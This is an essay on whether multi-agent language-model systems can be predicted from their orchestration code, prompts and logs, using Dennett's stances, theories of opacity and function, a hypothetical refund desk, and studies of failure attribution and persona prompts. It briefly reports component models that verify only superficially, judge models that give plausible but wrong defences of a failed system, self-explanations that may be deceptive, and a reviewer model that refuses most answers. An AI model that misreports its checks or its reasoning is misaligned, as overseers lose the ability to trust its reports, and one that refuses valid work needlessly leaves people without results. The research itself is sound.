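# Readable orchestration code, opaque language models: can a multi-agent AI system be predicted from its design?

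## Orchestrated language models and three ways to predict a system

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Many commercial AI systems contain several language models and an ordinary program that passes text between them. The program might send a customer's email to one model, send that model's output to a second, and then pay out money depending on the second model's output. Anyone with access to the program can read it line by line. Nobody can read the models this way, because training, not a programmer, set the billions of numbers inside them. The same input can also lead to different outputs, because the system draws each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. How much of such a system's behavior can someone predict from its design?

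Philosophy already has terms for this kind of question. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's moves and called them stances.

### Component models, prompts, roles and logs

The program that carries text between the models is sometimes called a harness or scaffold, but *orchestration code* is the most descriptive name. A *component model* is a language model that the orchestration code calls, and its *prompt* is the text it receives. Part of the prompt is usually fixed, meaning that an engineer wrote it once and the code sends it every time. The rest, such as a customer's email, changes from case to case. The fixed part typically sets the component's *role*, which is the job it is given, such as "sort incoming messages into the following categories".

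*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, characterises a component by its instructions, the context it receives, its tools, and the underlying model with its settings. A tool is a function, such as a database search, that the code runs when the model's output names it. By this description, the same underlying model counts as a different component each time it appears in a system under different instructions. A *swarm* is a system of several prompted component models and the orchestration code that connects them, even if there are only three models.

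Take an imaginary refund desk at an online shop. A router model receives each incoming message and outputs a category. If the category is "refund claim", a drafter model receives the message and the order record and proposes a payment. A checker model receives the same material plus the proposed sum, and outputs "approve" or "reject". The orchestration code then pays, unless the sum is above 100 euros. Stripped to its essentials, the code might read:

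```
label = router(message)
if label == "refund claim":
    amount  = drafter(message, order)
    verdict = checker(message, order, amount)
    if verdict == "approve" and amount <= 100:
        pay(customer, amount)
```

Any message that does not reach the last line goes to a member of staff. The words "router", "drafter" and "checker" stand for calls to language models. The shop's policy of refunding goods that arrive damaged or not at all appears only in the drafter's and checker's prompts, while the 100-euro limit appears only in the code.

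The desk's first step is an example of *routing*, which Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* defines as classifying an input and directing it to a specialised follow-up task. The guide's example is customer service, with refund requests as one category. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also uses refunds as an example. It lists refund approval among the tasks that are hard to reduce to fixed rules because they require judgement, and it recommends sending large refunds to a human. In its sample code, a "triage" model passes customers to other models, one of which has a tool for starting a refund.

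While the refund desk handles a message, the orchestration code can store everything that passes through it: the message, the router's label, the drafter's proposal, the checker's verdict and any payment. This record of one run is the *log*. Commercial logs are detailed. In an example in OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation of its logging service, a single turn lasted 97 seconds, and the log recorded three agents, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, with inputs, outputs and timings for the steps.

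Yue and colleagues distinguish between the reusable template, the structure that a particular run uses, and the trace that the run leaves behind. At the refund desk, the template is the code with its prompts. A question about opening hours uses only the router, while a refund claim uses all three models, and each run leaves its own log. Because a run's log exists only afterward, someone who wants to predict the next run has to work from the template and whatever they have learned about the components from earlier logs.

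### Fixed workflows and model-directed systems

A programmer set the order of steps at the refund desk before the first customer wrote in. The router influences the path, but only by selecting a branch already in the code. Anthropic calls systems like this *workflows*, meaning that language models and tools follow predefined code paths, and uses *agents* for systems in which language models direct their own process and use of tools. Since many people call both kinds of system agents, "model-directed" is a clearer name for the second. In the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes the two by whether the plan is in a script or a model decides turn by turn what to start next.

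Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real model-directed system, which is quite unlike the refund desk. A lead model receives a research question, writes a plan and creates subagents, which are other component models whose prompts it writes. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead model then either finishes or creates more subagents. The code does not fix the number of subagents, and early versions launched 50 for simple questions. The company's engineers report that runs differ even when the prompts are identical, and that small changes to the lead agent can change the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers did not predict.

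Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes an intermediate case, in which a model writes an orchestration script for the task at hand and the script then runs tens to hundreds of subagents. The user can read the script before it starts, save it and run it again. According to Anthropic's documentation, calling the clock or a random-number generator inside the script produces an error, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to subagents. The script's contents depend on what the model happens to write. Once written, the script is orchestration code like any other, though the subagents' outputs can still vary.

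*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of which arrangement companies use. It draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, and only one allowed unconstrained exploration, in an isolated test environment. One team's system for health insurance approvals always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom in how it carries out each step but cannot change their order. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 59% coordinated more than one model.

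That last figure is based on 22 answers and only roughly indicates the number of swarms. It counts distinct models, so it excludes systems that use one model in several roles and may include some that only pair a language model with a speech model. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Still, in both the interviews and the survey, teams reported deliberately limiting autonomy to make their systems more reliable. The refund desk resembles what these teams built, and it is a favourable case for prediction from design because at least its wiring is fixed.

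### The physical, design and intentional stances

Someone who knows exactly how a chess computer works, including its program, can predict its reply to any move by following the program's instructions. Dennett calls this the *design stance*. A design divides a system into parts, each with a function, and the predictor assumes that every part will perform its function. A radio engineer reading a wiring diagram, for example, works out what the circuit will do by assuming that each resistor and transistor works as it should. One machine can have several such descriptions, depending on what counts as the smallest part. For the chess computer, the smallest parts might be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Even an accurate drawing is not a design in this sense if it carries no information about what its parts are for.

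To predict from the *physical stance*, one ignores an object's function and uses its physical state and the laws of nature, as when someone looks at a branch and says that it will break under the snow. Only the physical stance can be used to predict a malfunction, because anyone using the design stance assumes that the object will work as designed. In principle, the physical stance would work for the chess computer too, since one could trace the input energies through the machine until it printed a reply, but Dennett thought this would be pointless labour. People fall back on the physical stance with computers mainly for breakdowns that are easy to locate, such as an unplugged machine.

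A player who can't do either calculation can still predict the computer's move by asking which move would be best. This is the *intentional stance*. "Intentional" here refers to beliefs, desires and other states that are about something, not to deliberateness. The player attributes to the computer certain information (where the pieces stand), goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and constraints (the rules), works out the most rational move given these, and predicts that move. This assumes both that the computer works as designed and that the design is optimal. A design-stance prediction fails if the computer malfunctions. An intentional prediction can also fail when the computer works perfectly but its program has a weakness, when the information and goals do not single out one best move, or when the player is weaker than the computer.

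In 1971 Dennett nevertheless thought it the best hope of the computer's human opponent, because the leading chess programs had already become "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance". Those designers could read every line of their programs. Three programmers, for example, wrote Chess 3.0, which had won the first North American computer championship the year before. The programs were hard to predict because they did so much calculation between a move and the reply. The refund desk is hard to predict for a different reason. Its code takes a minute to read, but three of its parts can't be read. The chess case therefore shows that a readable program does not guarantee a usable design stance, but it leaves open whether an unreadable component rules one out.

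Dennett treats the choice among stances as practical, and the same person can switch between them without contradiction. A person takes the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. By analogy, a customer deciding how to word a claim would take the intentional stance toward the refund desk, an engineer rewriting the checker's prompt would take the design stance, and a technician repairing a dead server would take the physical stance. The intentional stance does not require the machine to really have beliefs. In Dennett's 1971 definition, an intentional system is one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Anyone who dislikes the word "belief" can say "information-store" instead and make the same predictions.

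### Three predictions about the refund desk

**No payment will exceed 100 euros.** This follows from the code alone. A single line makes payments, and it runs only if `amount <= 100`, whatever the three models output. The prediction assumes that the comparison, the payment function and the computer work correctly, but it assumes nothing about the language models.

Its scope is still narrow. It would hold even if the desk paid the same customer 80 euros twice or never paid anyone. It also requires that there be no other way to pay out the money. In the OpenAI sample code, a model can call the refund tool directly, so a limit would have to be placed on the tool. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a service that enforces such limits. Its *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a rule that lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds only below 500 dollars.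 *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service evaluates each request outside the agent's own code before the tool runs, so the rule holds however the agent works internally. The rule covers only requests that pass through AWS's gateway.

**The desk will pay a certain share of valid claims.** We can predict very little about this share from the code. The code does rule out automatic payment of the full sum on a valid claim for 140 euros. For smaller claims, payment depends on the router producing the right label, the drafter producing a correct sum and the checker approving, and the six lines above don't show how often each of these happens.

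The number can come from counting past cases or from the intentional stance. In his paper, Dennett used the intentional stance to predict that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five, allowing for those who misheard, slipped or felt uncooperative. He relied on the assumption that people are well enough designed to get the answer right and to want to, rather than on a count of past answers. Someone could predict in the same way that the drafter will handle most straightforward claims correctly. A reader therefore cannot tell from the form of a prediction about a rate which method produced it.

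**Someone may want to predict the outcome of a particular unusual message.** Suppose a customer writes that a 60-euro lamp arrived intact, that a neighbour's child broke it during unpacking, and that a refund of half the price would seem fair. The code guarantees only that any payment will be at most 100 euros. A rate for valid claims doesn't help much, because it is unclear whether this claim is valid, and the log may hold no similar case. If we assume that the drafter performs its function, we can predict that it will propose the payment the policy requires, but we still have to work out the amount.

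We can next imagine a clerk who knows the policy and wants to apply it. Because the lamp arrived whole, this clerk would propose nothing. But a clerk who also cared about keeping customers might offer the 30 euros, and we may not be able to tell from the prompt which clerk to imagine. Dennett described predictions about a chess-playing machine as precarious in the same way, because they are only as good as the predictor's grasp of the machine's information and goals.

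The three predictions make two questions precise. Can we predict the refund desk's behaviour from the design stance, by assuming that the router, the drafter, the checker and the code each perform their function? If so, does that assumption depend on taking the intentional stance toward each component model, as it seemed to with the lamp?

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that philosophers still debate whether ascribing beliefs to AI systems is justified, partly because a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. The paper also argues that, for anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that the system is an agent. The second question about the refund desk is only whether a predictor could reach the same forecast without making the ascription, and one can investigate that without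 first deciding whether the drafter believes anything about lamps.

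## What reading the code, prompts and logs tells you

An engineer who takes over the refund desk can read its six lines of code, its three prompts and the logs of past runs. If the shop hosts its own models, she can also open the files that hold their *weights*, the numbers set during training. Whether she can predict the desk's behavior from its design depends first on how much of the system these materials let her see. Philosophers of science have terms for this, which they developed mainly for computer simulations such as climate models.

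### Opacity and transparency

Much of the debate starts from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A system can therefore be opaque to its customers but not to the engineer who maintains it, and it can stop being opaque to a person once she has studied it. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if her nature prevents her from knowing all of those elements.

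Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant. If the elements of the refund desk are its three model calls, the desk counts as transparent, because the log lists every call with its input and output. If they are the billions of multiplications inside each call, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters to anybody. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits the refund desk better, because the engineer wants to know why it paid or refused.

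In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules for turning inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code as written implements that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

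The refund desk's orchestration code is transparent in both its algorithm and its structure, because anyone who can program can see its rule for paying and how the lines carry out that rule. But a rule for the whole desk would have to cover every step from the customer's message to the payment, and the middle steps happen inside the models, where the engineer can't read them. The prompts contain the policy the shop wants, but the models' outputs may not follow it. So the desk as a whole lacks functional transparency, however well the engineer knows the code.

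Access to the weights does not explain a model's outputs either. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an input could trace the response of every unit in a neural network and arrive at its output, but this would not reveal why the network classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Engineers know the algorithm that trained the network but not the one it learned. If the shop rents its models from a company that keeps the weights secret, the engineer can't even do the tracing. Creel sets secrecy aside because she is concerned with the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access.

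Logs mainly provide run transparency, and some problems show up only there. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data. Studying the program would not reveal this. At the refund desk, an order record with the wrong delivery date could cause the system to refuse a valid claim. The log would contain the faulty record, even though the code and prompts looked fine.

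*On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, says that today's language models are opaque in Humphreys's sense because neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. Speed is probably the wrong thing to stress. As Creel points out, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. If a language model ran slowly enough for a person to watch every multiplication, that person would still not know why the refund was refused.

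### Understanding a prompt and knowing its effect

We can read and understand a prompt without knowing what it will make the model do. For example, the checker's prompt might contain the sentence "Approve the payment only if the refund policy allows it", which anyone who knows English can understand. But the wording alone doesn't determine which verdicts the checker will output when the code sends it this sentence with a message, an order and a sum, because they also depend on the model.

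With ordinary code, the two senses nearly coincide. Someone who understands `amount <= 100` knows what the computer will do with it, because the programming language defines its effect. There are exceptions, such as the built-in Python integration functions Creel describes. They accept several kinds of data and may not treat them as the programmer expects, so the program returns a number without performing the intended calculation. The programmer can look up the function's specification or write her own function, but no such specification exists for the effect of an English sentence on a language model.

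*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from ChatDev, a swarm that writes software, with component models in roles such as chief executive and product officer. A user asked it for the word-guessing game Wordle, and it produced a program with a fixed list of words. A more explicit request ruled out a fixed word bank and specified a new five-letter word at random each day. ChatDev again produced a program with a fixed list, along with new errors. Someone who read and fully understood the second request would have predicted the wrong program.

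The Wordle request passed through several component models, and the outcome alone does not show which of them lost the instruction. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how the swarm as a whole interprets requests. They found that better role instructions raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% with the same user request and the same model, GPT-4o, so the effect of one text also depends on the other texts around it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may well get Wordle right, but a reader would learn this only by trying it, because the wording of the request would be the same.

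The same gap affects components that check work. In many of the logs that Cemri and colleagues studied, the prompt asked for thorough verification, but the component checked only superficial matters, such as whether the code compiled or contained leftover "to do" comments. A chess program passed such a review even though it had bugs and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Similarly, an engineer who reads "check the refund against the policy" in the refund desk's code base can't tell from that instruction how thorough the check will be.

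In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations that control the configuration and deployment of every component. These organisations can read all their own prompts, but the paper still recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm, because scientific understanding of how language models behave is so limited.

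### What a log adds

Suppose a customer claims 140 euros for a broken coffee machine. The log contains the label "refund claim", the sum 140, the verdict "approve" and no payment. With the log and the code, an engineer can fully explain why the desk didn't pay: the sum was above the limit. The engineer can also tell that the desk would have paid 90 euros if the label and verdict had been the same.

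The lamp that a neighbour's child broke is a harder case. Suppose that the drafter proposed 30 euros and the checker output "reject". The log records this, and the code explains why no payment followed, but neither shows why the checker rejected the proposal. The reason may have been the policy in its prompt, the mention of the child, or the customer's suggestion of half the price. The log also doesn't show what the verdict would have been if the customer hadn't mentioned the child. The engineer worked out the answer for the coffee machine from a line of code, but no line of code determines the checker's verdict.

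Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked each one. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at one step, and she knows the values of all the variables at the step before, but she may still not understand which of those earlier values was the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong, unless she calculates the altered case or knows the model intimately. Susan has far more information than any log of the refund desk contains, since the log records nothing that happens inside the models.

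Creel warns that tracing one path through a system doesn't make the whole system transparent, and gives the example of an input that immediately produces an error message. A question about opening hours is a similar case at the refund desk, because an engineer can't learn from its log how the desk handles claims. A thousand logs would let the engineer count how often the checker rejected familiar kinds of claims, but they would still cover only some of the unlimited number of possible messages.

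The engineer could also resend the lamp message with the child left out and see what the checker outputs. This is often the best thing to do, but it is an experiment on the system rather than a reading of its records.

### Sorting failures into kinds

Researchers have measured how well people and models can diagnose failures from logs. Cemri and colleagues built the best-known classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts first read roughly 150 logs from five swarm frameworks (software packages for building swarms). The logs averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts started without a fixed list of failure types and added new types until reading more logs turned up no others.

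Three annotators then labelled 15 logs independently, five in each of three rounds, and revised the definitions after every round. In the final rounds their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final list has 14 kinds of failure, called modes. OpenAI's o1, a language model, applied these labels to all 1,642 logs from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong by their judgement.

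In the published version, the modes fall into three categories with these shares of the failures:

| Category | Share | Most frequent modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between components | 32.35% | mismatch between stated reasoning and action (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
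| Verification | 23.5% | incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) |

The annotators found the failures in the first row, 44% of the total, in logs of finished runs. The figure therefore doesn't show how many an engineer could have found by studying the design beforehand. Cemri and colleagues say that departures from the task or the assigned role can come from flaws in the swarm's design, poor instructions from the user, or limitations of the underlying model. They also warn that failures that look alike in the log can have different causes. When information is missing, for example, one component may have left it out of its message, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation.

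The agreement of 0.88 therefore shows that trained readers can describe a failure in the same terms, even with logs this long, once they have worked on the definitions together. Identifying which event caused the failure is a separate task.

### Finding the component and the step

Researchers call that task *failure attribution*. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 swarms. Human annotators marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a wrong final answer may result from an earlier error, so the decisive step may come before the failure is visible. The researchers gave the logs to language models,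 and the best method identified the right component in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Results on the same logs, a test set called Who&When, have improved greatly. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the failing step. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) followed recurring numbers or phrases and handoffs between components to select the parts of the log that led to the final result, then asked a model about those parts. They compared their method with ten others and also used a second test set, LongRCA, whose 1,140 logs average 156 steps.

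*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the diagnosis of a failure depends on what the log contains. The Who&When logs contain the components' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged this too little for a reliable diagnosis in at least 21% of cases. They recorded 220 new failures with the inputs, the prompts and a description of the system's architecture, and kept the systems runnable so that a diagnosing model could rerun them from a chosen step.

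| Study | Logs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | own logs, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
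| Chen and colleagues | own logs, complete | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | own logs, complete, with re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Each figure from Zheng and colleagues is the best result that any of the models achieved. Their percentages for the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently used 28 logs, and a single log changes the result by more than three percentage points.

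The figures are far better than random guessing, which would find the right step in a 156-step log less than 1% of the time. They are still well short of what an engineer would want, even though the conditions were favourable. Every diagnosing model was told that the run had failed. In the tests by Luo and colleagues on Who&When, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues shown in the table, it was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy in identifying the step from the complete logs fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

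When Chen and colleagues withheld the prompts, the list of components and tools, and the description of the architecture, but left the inputs and outputs of each step, accuracy in identifying the component at fault fell from 66% to 57%. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step fell from 30% to 23%. Reading the design therefore helps a good deal with diagnosis, but even a reader with the design, the complete log and the correct answer missed the decisive step in about seven cases out of ten.

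Part of the shortfall may come from the readers rather than the logs. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models as they processed a log. With one 7-billion-parameter model and the short logs, the classifier identified the failing step in 47.6% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in 14.3% at best. The log and the model's processing of it evidently contained information missing from its answers. The classifier was trained on other logs with the failing step marked, so it may also have learned where annotators tend to place the error. Even so, the accuracy of today's readers doesn't set an upper limit on how much information a log contains.

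Experts also disagree about which component and step caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the same failures independently, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to kappa. The experts settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Even when the facts are agreed, the answer depends on the rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose the drafter proposes 60 euros for a claim that the policy excludes, the checker approves it, and the desk pays. Under the definition in Zhang and colleagues' study, the decisive step is the drafter's, because it is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the payment. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker's step, because the run could still be saved until the checker, whose job was to catch such errors, missed this one.

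Models come close to human experts on a coarser question: whether a failure on a test task was caused by the AI system or by a defect in the task itself. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports an agreement of 0.833 for the best configuration, in which the judging model could execute code and run tests as well as read the log. Weaker judges tended to blame the task and produce plausible defences of the system, so a fluent explanation of a log is poor evidence that it is right.

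### Are swarms readable because they use language?

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Conversable Complexity*. They propose large groups of language models as a new kind of system for research on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. They argue that complex systems are usually hard to interpret, and that the ones that are easy to interpret are too simple for much to emerge. In a cellular automaton, for example, a grid of cells changes according to fixed rules, and an observer can look up any cell's next state in a small table. A language model has no such table, but the models exchange messages in natural language, so an observer can read the messages and even ask a model why it did something. Najarro and colleagues therefore call such a group "complex yet interpretable".

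Najarro and colleagues list six channels through which an observer can study a component. Three involve the inside of the model or the causes of its output. An observer can trace an output to features of the input or parts of the network, extract concepts from the activations, or reconstruct the internal circuits that perform a computation. The other three don't require access to the model's internals. An observer can test its behaviour on many inputs, read its intermediate text and question it, or examine what it leaves in shared files and tool calls. Najarro and colleagues concede that legible evidence is not always reliable, since a model's account of its own reasons can be deceptive or incomplete. They recommend combining evidence from several channels.

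Some of the logs clearly support their position. In one that Cemri and colleagues discuss, a component that handled a phone service did not pass on the required format for the username. The supervising component did not request it, and the logins failed repeatedly. Anyone can follow this by reading the messages, but it would be far harder to find if the components exchanged only lists of numbers.

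Najarro and colleagues cite a definition of interpretability that has three aspects: legibility, predictability and causal traceability. Swarms do well on legibility, as the agreement between the MAST annotators shows. Causal traceability is much weaker. Models that read far faster than people still miss the decisive step in about half of the Who&When logs and three quarters of the LongRCA logs, which suggests that reading the messages is not enough to trace a failure to its source. None of the attribution studies tests predictability, because they all examine finished runs. A reader who can follow every message in a finished run may still be unable to predict what the checker will output in the next one.

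The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because artificial-life researchers mostly want to explain patterns across a population, such as how a norm spreads, and seldom need to explain a single output. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution also works better in aggregate than case by case. If the refund desk made 200 wrong payments in a year, a model that read the logs might correctly identify the drafter as the source of most of them, but still be wrong about many individual payments.

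## Whether a prompted model is a part with a known function

An engineer who can't tell why the checker rejected a claim may still be able to predict how the refund desk will behave. One of Dennett's examples of a design-stance prediction is that heavy pruning will make a plant's foliage denser. A gardener can predict this without knowing any plant physiology, even though nobody designed the plant.

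The case for taking the design stance toward the refund desk has four premises:

1. We can predict a system from the design stance if we know its functional parts, the function of each part and how the parts connect.
2. The parts can be large, like the strategy-generators in Dennett's chess computer, and we need not know how a part performs its function.
3. The router, the drafter and the checker are functional parts, and their prompts tell us their functions.
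4. The orchestration code tells us how they connect.

If all four premises are true, we can predict the refund desk from the design stance. The first two come from Dennett, and the fourth is true of the refund desk. The second premise allows for unreadable parts, so the fact that nobody can read the models is not an objection. Similarly, a radio engineer doesn't need to know the physics of each resistor. The third premise is doubtful, and whether it is true depends on what "function" means.

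### Proper functions and Cummins functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan distinguishes two notions of function. A thing's *proper function*, a term from her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, is roughly the effect for which someone made it or selection preserved it. Its *Cummins function* is what it contributes to a capacity of the system containing it.

The name comes from Cummins (1975), whose *Functional Analysis* uses an assembly line as an example. We explain how the line can produce a car by listing what the worker or machine at each point can do and the order in which they do it. Each one's function is the capacity this explanation cites. A part's function is thus relative to an analysis of how a system is able to do something. Its function is to do X if it can do X in that system and the analysis adequately explains the system's ability partly by citing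 this capacity. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how blood carries oxygen and food around the body. The same underlying model can therefore have one function as router and another as checker.

The two notions give different answers about the checker. The engineer put it in the code to stop refunds that the policy excludes, so that is its proper function. Anyone can learn this from the prompt, but it is a fact about what the engineer intended. Cummins points out that a designer's belief that a part will do its job explains why the part is there, whether or not the part actually does the job.

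Under Cummins's definition, the checker has the function of stopping excluded refunds only if it can recognise them. He sets aside the everyday usage in which a safety device that can't prevent accidents still has the function of preventing them. He also lists complex computers among the things whose intended and real functions are likely to differ.

This creates a dilemma for the third premise. If "function" means proper function, we can learn the checker's function from the prompt, but we can't predict its verdicts from that alone. If it means Cummins function, knowing the function does help with prediction, because ascribing a capacity to a part means saying how it would behave in a range of circumstances. But we can't learn from the prompt whether the checker has that function. The dilemma applies to resistors too, but the manufacturer's testing shows that they can do what they are for.

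Cummins adds that a functional analysis explains more when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole, when they differ from it in kind, and when their organisation is complex. Automata theory impressed him because it shows how parts that merely store ones and zeros could together solve logic problems. The refund desk does poorly on all three counts. It can refuse invalid claims largely because it contains a checker that can recognise them, and only six lines of code connect its parts. The analysis therefore explains little about how the desk judges claims, but the engineer could still use it to predict the desk's decisions accurately if they knew how well the checker judges.

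### Who knows the purpose and who knows the structure

*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that Dennett's design stance is really two stances. Someone who takes the *intentional designer stance* assumes that a designer gave the parts their functions, and treats that designer as a rational agent with goals and beliefs. Someone who takes the *teleological design stance* assigns the functions herself, using what she knows about what the parts can do. For example, investigators of a gas explosion may conclude that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator, although nobody designed it to be one.

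At the refund desk, an engineer who relies on the checker's prompt to predict its verdicts is taking the intentional designer stance. She attributes beliefs and goals to whoever wrote the prompt, not to the model. But if she finds in the logs that the checker rejects almost every claim in which the customer suggests an amount, she could treat it as a filter for such claims. Nobody intended it to be one, but she might predict its verdicts better that way.

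The makers of a radio know what each part is for and how its structure lets it do that job. At the refund desk, the shop knows what the checker is for, while the company that trained the model knows its architecture and training procedure but has never seen the shop's refund policy. Nobody knows the algorithm that the model learned.

Vermaas and colleagues also discuss objects that people select rather than make, such as a pebble used as a paperweight. The checker is partly made and partly selected, because the engineer wrote its prompt but selected its model. Selecting a pebble is safe because anyone can feel that it is heavy enough, but it is harder to tell whether a model will apply a refund policy correctly.

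Still, the model's origin gives some reason for confidence. Vermaas and colleagues describe Millikan's argument that if an organism came to behave rationally by pure accident, anyone who knew this would be foolish to expect the behaviour to continue. The expectation would be justified if the organism had been designed to be rational. Companies train their models to follow instructions, so a model told to check something does some checking by design. But they train for instructions in general, so we can infer little about how accurately the model will apply one shop's rules.

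### Do role prompts change what a model does?

Dennett says the functions that turn a diagram into a design can be "intended or observed". A diagram of the refund desk with boxes labelled "router", "drafter" and "checker" records the intended functions. Experiments can show how closely the observed functions match them.

Many role prompts contain a *persona*, a description of who the model is supposed to be, such as "You are an expert in law". In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested personas with nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But in many tasks, personas with expertise in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well. On average, each step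 closer to the right field added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more. The researchers also gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. This changed scores significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually lowering them, by almost 30 points in the most extreme cases. These figures describe the worst name or colour for each task, so the typical effect is smaller, but irrelevant personas also lowered scores on average. Larger models were not significantly more robust. The models date from 2024, and today's may behave differently. An engineer couldn't have predicted these effects by reading the prompts, since nothing in "Your favorite color is green" suggests that it would affect arithmetic.

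These tasks all have definite right answers, but *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. A plain prompt did better than an expert role on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology.

A component's role usually gives it a job as well as an identity. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied a swarm in which one model played a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, both with and without the role instructions. They tested three models on up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems. All three components stated their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with the instructions and in at least 85% without them. Removing the instructions therefore turned the team into three solvers working one after another.

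The role prompts therefore changed what the components did. Most of the change came from a single instruction telling the Planner not to give a final answer. Part of it may have come from the replacement prompt, which asked every component for an answer. Dividing the work into roles did not make the team's first answers more accurate. For two of the models, accuracy was about the same with and without roles, and for the third it was five percentage points higher without them.

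The Reviewer is the closest match to the refund desk's checker. Its prompt instructed it to approve only complete answers in the right form. After it approved an answer, an outside evaluator with access to the solution returned a verdict and, if the answer was wrong, a hint. The prompt also ruled out approval in the round after a failed answer, but this rule accounted for only 19% of the Reviewer's refusals with gemma-4. In later rounds where it was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third component of the team without roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model instructed to criticise will look for flaws.

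This strictness reduced the share of wrong answers the team corrected. With gemma-4, the team with roles eventually corrected 22% of its wrong first answers, while the team without roles corrected 61%. In a single follow-up run on 400 problems, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted every answer regardless of the Reviewer's verdict, and the share corrected rose from 20% to 61%. So in this swarm the Reviewer mostly kept the team from getting the evaluator's hints. A strict reviewer could still be useful where outside evaluations are expensive.

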